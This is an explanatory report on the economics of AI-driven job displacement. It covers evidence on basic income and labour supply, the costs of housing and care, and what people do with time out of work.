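Lottery prizes can be large enough to change someone's income for life. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) compared Swedish players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. For every $100 they won, players earned about $1.10 less a year, and the effect began soon after the win and lasted. Their model implies that a 20-year-old would earn 17 cents less over their lifetime for each extra dollar of unearned income, and a 60-year-old four cents less.

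Mikhail Golosov, Michael Graber and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect in American tax records. Winners' households earned about $2.30 less a year for every $100 won, roughly twice the Swedish figure. When they converted the prizes into a flow of unearned income, the researchers estimated that each extra dollar reduced earnings by about 50 cents. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote (2001) studied Massachusetts lottery prizes paid in yearly instalments, which resemble a basic income more closely, and estimated that each dollar reduced earnings by only about 11 cents.

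These winners' neighbours received nothing, whereas a basic income would go to everyone. If everyone had more to spend, shops and restaurants would need more staff, which would raise hours. But employers and unions might also agree to shorter weeks if most workers wanted them.

#### Alaska

Alaska's dividend is permanent and goes to all residents, so its measured effects include those of neighbours' spending. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu used a method called synthetic control, comparing Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no fall in the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%.

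Jones and Marinescu suggest that residents spent their dividends locally, which created jobs and offset any fall in the number of people who wanted to work. The increase in part-time jobs suggests that some people did choose shorter hours. The dividend is usually only $1,000 to $2,000 a year, so we can't tell from Alaska how people would respond to $12,000.

#### Cost or success

If a worker on $30 an hour chose to earn 13 cents less for each dollar of a $12,000 annual payment, they would work about 50 fewer hours a year, or one hour a week. If they chose to earn 50 cents less, they would work 200 fewer hours, or nearly four a week. A basic income would noticeably shorten the average week only if people responded like the lottery winners Golosov and colleagues studied.

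If the payment is meant to keep people employed, a fall in working hours is a drawback, because the country produces less and collects less tax. Golosov and colleagues estimate that each dollar of unearned income reduces taxes on earnings by about ten cents. But a payment meant to give people more leisure succeeds only if they work less.

Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, object that generous support could "idle millions of workers". That would be a serious loss in a country with unfilled jobs. Dynan and colleagues point out that the idleness would matter much less if AI had left too few jobs for everyone who wanted one. A person who chose to leave a job could then make room for someone else.

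People who have already lost work to AI may not have the option of working more. A payment would give them more money to make use of the time they have, but it would not give them more free time.

### Other objections

#### Inflation

If the government printed or borrowed $3.24 trillion a year while factories, builders and shops were already working at capacity, prices would rise and the payment would buy less. American consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022, after the government borrowed money to send to households while the pandemic was disrupting supply. Economists disagree about how much of the rise the payments caused.

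A basic income funded by taxes moves spending power from one group to another, so it adds much less to total demand. It would still add something, because poorer people spend more of each dollar than rich people. AI could also raise the supply of many goods. In rural Kenya, Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied cash transfers worth more than 15% of the local economy and found that prices rose by only about 0.1%. Local businesses had spare capacity, so they could sell more without raising prices much. Where supply cannot expand, as with housing in many cities, sellers or landlords could capture some of the payment by charging more.

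#### Dependence on the state

People who live on a public payment depend on politicians to keep paying it. In 2016, Alaska's governor cut the dividend the state pays its residents to about half of what the usual formula would have produced, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. People without work can't respond to a cut by striking or changing jobs, as workers can.

Supporters of public ownership reply that a government can cut a tax-funded benefit with a narrow majority, but would find it harder to give up shares. But Alaska kept its fund and still reduced the payments from it. Putting the shares in individual accounts might protect people better, though Dynan and colleagues warn that some would invest badly or spend the money early if they could sell the shares freely. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that unions run unemployment benefits and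 retraining, which would also give people without jobs an organisation to bargain for them.

#### Countries without AI companies

Most of these proposals tax American companies to pay Americans. Suppose AI replaces the staff of a call centre in Manila that serves American customers. The Philippines would lose the wages and the taxes on them, while the AI company's profits and the savings of the call centre's clients would be mainly in the United States. An American basic income would pay the Filipino workers nothing. Many countries also lack a system for sending payments quickly. Anthropic cites an International Labour Organization estimate that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection.

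Governments could tax AI services where customers use them, even if the companies selling them are based abroad. France in 2019 and Britain in 2020 adopted taxes on the local revenue of large digital companies, and the United States responded by threatening tariffs. A tax on local use would also raise little in a country that lost export jobs but bought few AI services.

A country can also own part of the AI industry without hosting it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds shares in thousands of foreign companies, including large American technology firms, so Norwegians will benefit if those companies prosper. Norway had decades of oil revenue to invest, but poorer countries would have to save first or rely on richer ones to share the gains.

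## Housing and other costs that AI may not lower

People can afford to work less only if their wages and public payments exceed their living costs. AI may make software, manufactured goods and much office work very cheap, but households also pay for housing, which needs land, and for care and teaching, which need other people's time. If these stay expensive, people will have to keep working to afford them.

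### The hours needed for essentials

Suppose a household works 40 hours a week at a constant hourly wage and spends everything it earns. Housing takes 14 hours' pay and everything else takes 26. If the price of everything else falls by 90%, those purchases take only 2.6 hours' pay, so the household can keep its standard of living by working 16.6 hours. If rents then rise by half, housing takes 21 hours' pay and the household must work 23.6 hours.

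The household is still far better off than at the start, since rents would have to rise by 167% to bring it back to 40 hours of work. But housing now takes almost nine-tenths of its working time, so further price cuts elsewhere would hardly help. A fall in pay would hurt more. If the hourly wage also dropped by a tenth, the household would have to work 26.2 hours.

Fourteen hours is close to the American average. Housing, including utilities and furniture, took 33.9% of household spending in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). That is equivalent to 13.6 hours of a 40-hour week. Shelter alone took 21.5%, which is low partly because many older owners have paid off their mortgages.

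Poorer households spend a larger share of their spending on housing. For the poorest fifth, the share was about 42% in 2024, as implied by the changes in spending that Meyers, Paulin and Thiel report for that year and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' total for the group. Among renters, 49% spent more than 30% of their income on rent and utilities in 2024, and 26% spent more than half, according to the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies' *Six Takeaways from America's Rental Housing 2026* (2026).

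The next table applies the same price changes to workers with these spending patterns.

| Share of budget spent on housing | Hours at first | Hours after other prices fall by 90% | Hours after rents also rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (the example) | 40 | 16.6 | 23.6 |
| 42% (poorest fifth) | 40 | 19.1 | 27.5 |
| 50% (heavily burdened renter) | 40 | 22.0 | 32.0 |

The Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies found that rents rose 30% after inflation between 2001 and 2024, while renters' incomes rose 9%. Lower-income renters had $210 a month left after paying for housing, 60% less than in 2001.

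A 90% fall in other prices is also a long way off. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compared American industries that used AI heavily with the rest. In 2022 and 2023, prices in the AI-heavy industries rose about two percentage points a year more slowly than past trends would suggest. At that pace, it would take more than a century for their products to become 90% cheaper relative to others. Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the difference, and inflation in those years was unusually high and uneven.

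### Care and teaching

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) explains why some services keep getting more expensive while factory goods get cheaper. It gives the example of a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labour and which nobody wants played faster. Teaching is similar, because parents judge a school partly by how few pupils it has per teacher.

Schools and factories compete for workers, so wages in both tend to rise together. If productivity and wages in factories both rise by 2% a year, the labour cost of an air conditioner stays the same. A teacher who gives the same lesson to the same number of pupils also earns 2% more each year, so the lesson costs 2% more. After 35 years, the lesson costs twice as much relative to the air conditioner, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

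Baumol's cost disease looks milder when prices are measured in hours of work. If everyone's pay doubles and the price of child care doubles too, a parent who spends five hours' pay a week on child care still spends five hours' pay. Child care is no less affordable, but the parent cannot work fewer hours to pay for it. *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022) reports that Baumol thought growing economies could afford more expensive services because people would have more of everything else as well.

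That reassurance depends on wages in different jobs rising together, which AI could prevent. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme 2030 scenario, knowledge workers' pay falls while other workers' pay rises, so an accountant would have to work 51% longer to pay for an hour of a carer's time.

AI might also take over some of the work in schools and hospitals. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, found that these services can become relatively dearer even if AI automates them as fast as the rest of the economy. Their model implies

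relative price of services = (*w* / *c*)ᵐ⁻ˢ

Here *w* is the cost of having a person do a task and *c* the cost of having a machine do it. The exponent is the share of tasks that machines do in the rest of the economy (*m*) minus the share they do in services (*s*). In the model, automation raises wages and therefore *w*. Services rely more on people, so their costs rise more than costs in the rest of the economy.

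Suppose machines do 25% of tasks in services such as care and 40% in the rest of the economy, and cost 20% less than people. If machines take over another 5% of all tasks in both, services become 0.3% more expensive relative to other things. If they take over only another 2.5% in services, the relative price of services rises by 0.9%. Wages rise by about 2% in both cases, so an hour's pay buys slightly more care than before.

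Bastani and colleagues' own estimates for the European Union are also modest. If automation is half as fast in public services as elsewhere, the economy grows by 12%, and the cost disease adds less than 0.1% of national output to government deficits. These results assume that companies can easily obtain more machines. If they cannot, wages fall in the model.

Evidence from past decades is mixed. *Productivity growth in Europe* (2026) reports some signs of Baumol's cost disease, mainly in prices, while *Service costs aren't exploding anymore*, from the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that the problem has eased in the United States. So cost disease by itself seems unlikely to cancel out a large gain from AI, though it limits how far working hours can fall for families that buy a lot of care.

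Baumol expected amateurs to take over some of the services that became too expensive. Parents who worked a shorter week could look after their own children instead of paying for a nursery. They would need less pay, but they would spend part of their new free time on unpaid care.

### Land and the price of homes

Housing is a larger obstacle. *No Price Like Home*, by Knoll, Schularick and Steger, tracks house prices in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. Adjusted for inflation, prices barely changed until the mid-twentieth century and then rose steeply. Between 1950 and 2012 they rose 3.3-fold on average, while construction costs rose only 1.5-fold and were roughly flat after the 1970s.

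Knoll and colleagues attributed the rest to land, using the equation

growth in house price = (growth in land price)ᵅ × (growth in construction cost)¹⁻ᵅ

where each growth figure is a multiple, such as 3.3, and α is land's share of a home's value. With α at one-half, land prices must have risen about 7.5-fold, which accounts for 84% of the rise in house prices. Using a share of one-quarter or three-quarters instead changes the result only to 76% or 92%. Land's contribution was 89% in the United States and 73% in Britain.

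The researchers mostly inferred land prices from house prices and construction costs, though the results closely match recorded land prices in four countries. These inferred prices therefore include anything that makes a home cost more than its building, such as the value of permission to build. A field next to a growing city may be worth many times more once its owner is allowed to build houses on it. Part of the scarcity may come from planning rules, so the study does not prove that rich countries are running out of physical land.

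#### Whether AI would raise rents

Cheap goods leave people with more money to spend on housing, but only if they do not buy a lot more of the cheap goods. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with one good that machines make ever more cheaply and another in fixed supply, such as land. In the model,

total rent on the fixed good = *k* × (total resources − spending on the automated good)

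where *k* measures how much people want the fixed good compared with other uses of their money. Rent rises only if total spending on the automated good falls.

A household that earns $1,000 a week might spend $650 of it on things that AI then makes 90% cheaper. If it buys the same amount as before, it spends $65 and can offer some of the $585 it saves for a better home. If it buys ten times as much, it still spends $650 and has nothing extra to offer. Song's paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which is more likely. People probably have limited use for ten times as much software and clothing, so some rise in rents is plausible.

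Song also treats people's resources as given. Households could instead use the saving to work less, and would then have no extra money to bid for homes. But those who keep working full time can outbid them, as with other positional goods.

AI companies need land and energy themselves. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) points out that part of the gain from AI goes to the owners of such scarce inputs. This probably matters more for electricity bills than for rents, because data centres occupy little of the land where people want to live.

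### When landlords capture cash payments

A payment meant for tenants can end up as higher rent if builders cannot add homes and landlords know that tenants have more to spend. France extended housing benefit to all low-income households in the early 1990s. Fack (2006), in *Are housing benefit an effective way to redistribute income?*, found that each extra euro of benefit raised new claimants' rents by 78 cents. The benefit also let more students rent homes of their own, but the supply of homes barely responded.

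The effect of housing subsidies on rents can fade when supply grows. *Housing subsidies* (Grislain-Letrémy and Trevien, 2023) followed the French market until 2016. Rents for one- and two-room flats rose at first, but the effect was no longer significant after 2000, as investors added one-room flats. The supply of larger homes did not grow, and their rents stayed higher. Tenants without the benefit also paid more, perhaps because landlords often set a rent before they know who will apply.

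Landlords would probably capture less of a basic income than they did of housing benefit, because recipients could spend it on anything. If recipients split each extra dollar the way the average American household splits its spending, 34 cents would go to housing, or 42 cents for households in the poorest fifth. If no new homes were built, that money would go to landlords and sellers. Taxes to fund the payment would reduce the effect, since taxpayers would have less to bid for homes.

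Landlords can also target rent increases more precisely at housing benefit than at a general payment. The French research institute IPP notes that some housing benefit recipients, particularly students, are easy to identify. But Grislain-Letrémy and Trevien warn that replacing housing benefit with a single general payment could still raise rents if the number or quality of homes did not increase.

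Nobody has yet tested a large, permanent payment to everyone in a city with a housing shortage, so there is little direct evidence on how it would affect rents. The cash transfers in rural Kenya described earlier barely raised prices, but building there is much easier than in Paris or San Francisco. The OpenResearch trial had too few recipients to affect any city's rents.

### How losing a job can lead to losing a home

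Rent and mortgage payments stay the same when a salary stops. The bookkeeper from the earlier example, who spends 40 weeks out of work, has $21,600 to live on: $15,600 in unemployment insurance and $6,000 in savings. Suppose she needs $1,500 a month for everything except her mortgage.

The median American mortgage payment was $1,600 a month in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Housing* (2026), but $2,300 for people who had moved in the previous two years. With the $1,600 payment, she needs about $28,600 over the 40 weeks and is $7,000 short, or more than four payments. With the $2,300 payment, she is about $13,500 short, or almost six payments. American lenders can generally begin foreclosure, the process of taking back the home, once a borrower is more than 120 days behind.

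Finding work may not solve the problem, because the bank based her loan on her old salary. Her new job pays $3,900 a month before tax, and if she has the larger mortgage, she needs $3,800 a month even before she starts to repay what she owes. She could sell the house and rent somewhere cheaper. But if AI displaced many office workers in the same city, they might all try to sell at once, and she could get less for the house than she owes on it.

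Tenants can usually move more cheaply than owners, but they can also lose their homes sooner. In many American states, a landlord can start eviction proceedings within weeks of a missed payment. A tenant without a job may then struggle to find another landlord who will accept her.

Many renters can't easily absorb a loss of income, even while unemployment is low. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 23% of renters, and 33% of those with family incomes below $25,000, had fallen behind on rent at some point in the past year. About 2% of renters had moved because of an eviction or the threat of one.

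Income support can help people who lose their jobs keep their homes. Joanne Hsu, David Matsa and Brian Melzer compared American states with more and less generous unemployment insurance. They estimated in 2018 that the extra benefits Congress provided during and after the 2008 financial crisis had prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures. Those benefits helped people until the job market recovered. If AI lowered a person's pay permanently, the same benefits would mainly give her time to move to a home she could afford.

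### Ways to lower housing costs

#### Building more homes

If planning rules cause much of the scarcity, governments can reduce it by letting people build more. American developers completed 608,000 flats in 2024, the most since 1986. By late 2025, asking rents had fallen slightly nationwide, and the falls were concentrated in the South and West, where developers had built the most. In Chicago, where they built less, the share of empty flats rose by only half a percentage point, according to the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies.

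A weak job market and lower immigration also reduced demand in 2025, so new supply was not the only cause. Auckland, New Zealand, provides a better test. In 2016 the city allowed denser building on about three-quarters of its residential land. The economist Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy compared Auckland with a weighted average of other New Zealand cities and estimated that, six years later, rents for three-bedroom homes were 22% to 35% lower than they would have been without the reform. Other economists dispute how much extra building the reform caused. If rents fell by a quarter in the household example, housing would take 10.5 hours' pay a week instead of 14.

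New homes may take years to help the poorest tenants. Over the past decade, the number of American homes renting for less than $1,000 a month fell by 7 million while the number of expensive ones grew. Homeowners may also oppose construction that would lower their home values, and 63% of American adults own a home.

#### Automated construction

Robots could make building cheaper, and Knoll and colleagues' equation gives an estimate of how much home prices would fall. If construction costs halved and land prices stayed the same, a home would cost 29% less where land makes up half of its value, but only 16% less where land makes up three-quarters. In an optimistic case where robots cut construction costs by 90% and land is half the value, homes would cost 68% less. If rents fell as much, the household in the example could live on seven hours' pay a week.

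However, buyers might use the savings from halved construction costs to compete for plots. If this doubled land prices, they would lose the whole benefit. Cheaper construction would help most where planning rules allow taller buildings, because each home would then need less land.

From January 2020 to December 2025, the price of materials for new American homes rose by 42% and the cost of employing construction workers by 24%, according to the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies. AI that speeds up design but not bricklaying could push construction wages up further, as it does in scenarios by Korinek and colleagues.

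#### Taxing land

A land-value tax charges owners for the value of their land but not the buildings on it. It does not discourage building, because a developer who replaces a car park with flats pays the same tax as before. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favour taxing income from things in fixed supply, including unimproved land, as AI displaces labour.

In theory, landlords cannot pass the tax on to tenants, because they already charge as much as tenants will pay and the amount of land does not change. Tenants would therefore pay the same rent as before and gain only if the government shared the revenue with them. In the household example, suppose rising land values caused the whole rent increase, which cost seven hours' pay. If the government taxed away that increase and gave the household an equal amount, the household would again need to work 16.6 hours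 instead of 23.6.

In *Does Georgism Work?*, Doucet asks whether landlords would pass a land tax on to tenants and whether assessors can value land separately from buildings. On the first question, Danish evidence supports the theory that landlords would not. Anne Kristine Høj, Mads Rahbek Jørgensen and Poul Schou found that when a 2007 reform changed land-tax rates in many municipalities, house prices adjusted by the full value of the expected tax change, so the people who owned land at the time bore the cost. A large new land tax would hurt recent buyers most, including those who, like the bookkeeper, owe nearly as much as their homes are worth.

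#### Public housing

Public landlords can set rents below the market level or link them to income, which would protect a tenant who lost her job. In Vienna, more than 40% of homes belong to the city or to non-profit associations with regulated rents. Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues note that many other governments have shifted from social housing towards housing allowances over the past 20 years.

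The French results suggest that this shift is a mistake where housing is scarce, because allowances can raise rents while new public homes add to supply. But a city that buys existing flats doesn't increase the supply, and one that builds needs land and planning permission like any developer. People who already have a public home benefit most, and someone who loses her job to AI could spend years on a waiting list.

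#### Moving to cheaper places

People pay high rents in big cities partly to be near well-paid jobs, so those who no longer need a job could leave. The median rent in 2025 was $1,450 a month in the American West and $915 in the Midwest. For someone who earns $30 an hour, the difference equals about four hours' pay a week.

The spread of remote work after 2020 shows how the housing market can change when people no longer have to live near an office. Arjun Ramani and Nicholas Bloom found that demand for homes moved from the centres of large American cities to their suburbs, while far fewer people left for other regions. Remote workers also wanted more space. John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland attributed more than half of the 24% rise in American house prices between late 2019 and late 2021 to remote work.

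People living on a modest basic income would probably push up prices less than remote workers did, because remote workers kept their salaries when they moved. Their leaving would also free up homes for people who still had jobs in the city. Moving could therefore save money for people without ties to a place. It would help less if the cheaper town had few doctors, or if a parent had to replace a grandmother's free child care with a paid nursery.

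## Whether time without a job becomes leisure

Suppose a woman has no job but can afford her living costs, including housing. She has about 40 more free hours a week than a full-time worker, plus the time she saves by not commuting. Housework, caregiving and looking for a job may take up many of those hours, and she may not enjoy the rest.

### Where the hours go

Americans aged 18 to 65, including those without jobs, averaged 32.9 hours of paid work a week in 2007 and 30.1 in 2010, after a deep recession. *Time Use During Recessions* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2011) used time diaries to find out what people did with the extra time.

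In a simple before-and-after comparison, about 80% of the lost work hours appear to have become leisure and almost none housework. But Americans had been gaining leisure and doing less housework for years, so some of that change would have happened anyway. To account for this, Aguiar and colleagues compared states. If paid work fell by one hour more in Nevada than in Texas, they looked at which other activities grew more in Nevada.

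The next table gives the approximate results. The job search estimate comes from the later version of the study, *Time use during the great recession*.

| Use of ten lost hours of paid work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Housework, shopping, repairs and care of adults | 3 |
| Sleep | 2 |
| Television | 1 |
| All other leisure | 2 |
| Education, health care and civic activities | 1.2 |
| Child care | 0.6 |
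| Job search | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Aguiar and colleagues estimated that about half of the lost work hours went to leisure, but they counted sleep as leisure. Without sleep, which Ramey and Francis left out of their measure, the share falls to about three hours in ten. One of those three went to television. At most two went to hobbies, exercise, reading and time with friends, because the category that includes them also covers eating and grooming.

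These state averages include people whose employers cut their hours as well as people who lost their jobs, so someone with no job might divide the time differently.

Young men have spent much of their extra free time on screens. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2017) studied men in their twenties, whose working hours have fallen further than those of older men. Better video games might have drawn them away from work, or they might have played more because they were working less. To distinguish between these explanations, the paper estimated how much gaming normally rises when young men have more free time. For example, if 10% more free time usually brings 25% more gaming, but gaming rises by 50%, the games have probably become more attractive.

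By this method, improvements in games and recreational computing since 2004 explain about half of the increase in young men's leisure. The same improvements would be expected to reduce their working hours by 1.5% to 3%, or 30 to 60 hours in a 2,000-hour year. The estimate depends on the assumption that young men's tastes did not change for other reasons.

Young men who work less because they enjoy gaming have gained leisure in the full sense, as long as someone else covers their living costs. Many live with their parents. Hurst points to surveys in which young men without degrees reported being happier in the mid-2010s than in the early 2000s, although fewer had jobs. The surveys don't show how these men will feel at 40, when they will have less work experience than their friends.

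Retired people also spend much of their time in front of a screen. In 2019, the Pew Research Center reported that Americans aged 60 and over spent more than half of their leisure, four hours and 16 minutes a day, on screens, mostly watching television. They also spent about seven waking hours a day alone. These averages include people who still work, and some of those who don't are ill or widowed. Watching television is still leisure, and Americans in the 1985 survey described earlier enjoyed it more than work. But few retired people seem to fill their days with the hobbies and company they might have looked forward to.

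### Unpaid work and job search

Women who lose a job often have less free time than men who lose one. Margaret Gough and Alexandra Killewald followed American couples and found in 2011 that unemployed women increased their housework about twice as much as unemployed men did.

Looking after children can be a pleasure or a burden. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, while those who become a child's main carer are often under more stress. It also describes a study of mothers in which those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worse than any other group, including mothers who had a job only because they needed the money.

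Unemployed people spend little time looking for work. Alan Krueger and Andreas Mueller estimated in 2010 that unemployed Americans spent about 41 minutes on it each weekday, and that Europeans spent much less. In a later survey, unemployed people felt especially sad while searching.

Job-search rules can also restrict what people do with the time they don't spend searching. Britain can require people on its main out-of-work benefit to spend up to 35 hours a week looking for a job. A claimant who has to record her applications and attend appointments can't go away for a fortnight, even if her search takes only an hour a day.

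### What unemployment does to well-being

The best-known study of life without work, published by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel in 1933, describes Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. The villagers had much more free time but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging. The researchers timed people on the main street with a stopwatch and found that the men walked slowly and kept stopping. The women walked faster because they had households to run, and the researchers described them as unpaid rather than unemployed.

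Some women missed the factory too. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one who longed to return, and not only for the wages. She felt that "one isn't really alive" when shut up at home by herself.

The study cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income, because the villagers lost both at once. Income clearly mattered, since the families who coped best had almost twice as much per head as those who had become apathetic.

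#### Following the same people over time

Later researchers separated the two with panel surveys, which question the same people every year. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) compared German men's life satisfaction when they had a job and when they did not, adjusting for changes in household income. Suppose a man's satisfaction falls from 7 to 6 out of 10 when he loses his job. If a similar loss of income lowers satisfaction by only 0.2 among men who keep their jobs, the other 0.8 must have another cause. The Winkelmanns found that this remainder was much larger than the effect of income.

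Part of the remainder could still be about money, since people who lose their jobs also have reason to worry about future income. Unhappy people may also be more likely to lose their jobs. Studies of factory closures largely avoid this second problem, because a closure puts everyone out of work, whatever their mood. According to Chan and colleagues, these studies confirm that losing a job harms mental health. One in Denmark found that mortality among displaced workers was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later. Denmark has generous benefits, so poverty is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

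Unemployment lowers people's day-to-day mood less than their satisfaction with life. Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans to describe the previous day and how they had felt during each part of it. The unemployed felt worse than the employed during the same activities, such as meals or housework. But they spent more of the day on pleasant activities while the employed were at work, and on average the two groups felt about equally good.

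#### What people lose besides pay

Jahoda later argued that, besides income, a job provides a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, status, regular activity and a share in a common purpose. The psychologist David Fryer replied that lack of money causes most of the harm of unemployment, because it leaves people unable to plan.

Chan and colleagues describe an Australian study that compared the two theories among unemployed people. Financial strain was the best predictor of poor well-being. Status, structure and purpose also predicted well-being, but social contact and regular activity did not. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not tell which came first, and distress may have made some people feel that their days lacked structure. European studies find that unemployed people see their friends and family about as often as others do, but drop out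 of clubs and give up expensive outings, mainly because they are short of money.

#### Work and cash in a refugee camp

Hussam and colleagues used an experiment to separate the effects of work from those of income. They recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where refugees have no legal right to work, and randomly assigned the camp blocks where they lived to three groups. For eight weeks, one group received 450 taka (about $5.30) a week for answering a short survey. Another earned the same amount for part-time work, which involved walking around their block four times a day and recording what their neighbours were doing. The work took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. The control group received 50 taka for the survey.

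The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction and four other measures into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21 compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance, though it did raise life satisfaction. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which they could hardly have faked to please the researchers. After the eight weeks, about 70% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay, and most of these turned down about $2.50 for an easier task to keep working.

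Status within the family seems to explain part of the benefit. Men who worked felt more valuable to their families, while men who received only cash felt slightly less valuable. Women felt more valuable whether they worked or received only cash. The researchers found little sign that the company of others or a fixed timetable helped. Workers who received a calendar of their working days did no better than those who learned their schedule week by week, though both arrangements gave them some structure.

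The experiment is good evidence that work can help people in ways that money does not. But the refugees had fled mass killings, were barred from most jobs and spent hours each day with nothing to do. Someone with savings, a garden and the right to take a job would probably miss work less. The work in the experiment was also light and lasted only two months.

Seven and a half hours of work a week was enough to produce the benefit. In 2019, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues used a large British panel survey to show that people who moved from unemployment into jobs of eight hours a week or less had better mental health, and that longer hours brought no clear further improvement. People may find work because their health is improving, so the British result is less certain than the experimental one. If both results are right, a very short working week could preserve most of the psychological benefit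 of a job and still leave people far more leisure than they have now.

### Whether unemployment is a fair test

Unemployed people did not choose their free time, have little money to enjoy it, and often feel that others look down on them. People whom AI made rich enough to stop working would have none of these problems. Retired people, lottery winners and artists with a guaranteed income are a better comparison, though each group differs in other ways.

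#### Retirement

Most people adapt well to retirement. Chan and colleagues report that over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70% felt much the same throughout, 25% felt worse and then recovered, and 5% felt steadily better. The study included only people who lived for at least eight years after retiring, so it left out some in the poorest health.

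Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that illness, an employer or a relative's needs forced them to stop working. Their well-being is lower than that of people who chose to retire, even after researchers allow for differences in health and income. An accountant who stops working at 58 because AI has taken over her job may therefore feel more like an unemployed person than a pensioner.

Unemployed people who reach retirement age provide a more direct test of stigma. Their income and daily routine hardly change, but others now see them as retired. In Germany, their life satisfaction rises significantly. A study of several European countries found that depression fell by 23% when unemployed people passed the early retirement age. Part of the improvement may also come from no longer having to look for work.

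If stigma causes much of the harm, joblessness should hurt less where it is common. Consistent with this, a British study found that unemployed people felt less bad when their partner, or many people of their own sex in the region, were also out of work. If AI displaced workers in only a few occupations, they would probably face the usual stigma. If it displaced most workers, being without a job might come to feel normal, but those still employed could worry more about losing theirs.

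Retirement does have drawbacks. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different pension rules and found that early retirement lowers cognitive ability. Retirees also lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, although those who leave exhausting jobs often gain some. Volunteers do better, and the benefits appear with as little as one hour a week and grow little beyond two. People who are already healthy and sociable are more likely to volunteer, so studies of volunteering probably overstate how much it helps.

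#### Lottery winners

Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players five to 22 years after they won. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than winners of small ones, and the difference did not fade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and less certain.

This evidence about money is encouraging, but we can learn little from it about life without a job, because 85% to 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working, according to Chan and colleagues. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours instead of quitting. Most people who can afford to choose seem to want both a job and more free time.

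#### Ireland's basic income for artists

In 2022, the Irish government began paying €325 a week to 2,000 artists chosen at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants. Compared with applicants who were not chosen, recipients spent several more hours a week on their art and earned less from other jobs. They were also less likely to feel depressed or anxious. The government announced a permanent successor to the scheme in 2025.

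The artists used the money more to do the work they preferred than to stop working. This supports the view that people with an income and a purpose can organise their own time. But artists already have a vocation and colleagues who respect it. A call-centre worker who received the same payment might not know what to do next, and the scheme did not include anyone like her.

### Free time that other people share

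Daily surveys support Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote's argument that free time is worth more when others have it too. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim (2014) analysed responses from more than 500,000 Americans and found that employed and unemployed people both felt better at weekends, by similar amounts, even though the unemployed were free all week. Both groups spent more time with friends and family at weekends, which explained about half of the improvement. Free weekdays are worth less to unemployed people because the people they would like to see are at work.

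Couples also try to take time off together. When France introduced the 35-hour week, some women's employers adopted it before their husbands' employers did. Dominique Goux, Eric Maurin and Barbara Petrongolo found that these husbands then worked about half an hour less a week. Chan and colleagues report that couples who retire together tend to be happier than those in which one partner retires first.

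When total free time rises, families do not always spend more time together. Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis cite research on American families in which shared leisure fell as a state's unemployment rate rose from a low level, and increased again only when unemployment was high.

A shorter week can have the same problem if people take different days off. If two friends each take a random weekday off, their days coincide on average once every five weeks. Four friends would all be off together only once every 125 weeks, or about two and a half years. If all four had Fridays off, they would share a free day every week. But hospitals, shops and restaurants have to stay open, so some people would have to work on the shared day off, as many low-paid workers already do at weekends.

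### Work as a source of meaning

In an American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Some philosophers agree. Rousse, in *A post-work world would be a solipsistic nightmare*, argues that people come to understand the world by trying, failing and being answerable to others, and that they do this mainly at work. He fears that without work they would become spectators of life. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, who weighs the hopes and fears in Life & Letters (2026), also describes himself as "filled with dread".

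Stephen Cave, who directs an institute on technology and humanity at Cambridge, argues in the Financial Times article *The dystopian fantasy of uselessness* that the fear of becoming useless rests on three mistakes. The first is to think that an activity is worthwhile only if nobody does it better. Millions of people still play Go, although a computer beat one of the best players in 2016, and Cave runs marathons without expecting to win. The second is to think that a meaningful life requires a struggle to survive, which few office jobs involve anyway. The third is to judge a good life by today's jobs, most of which have existed for only a few decades.

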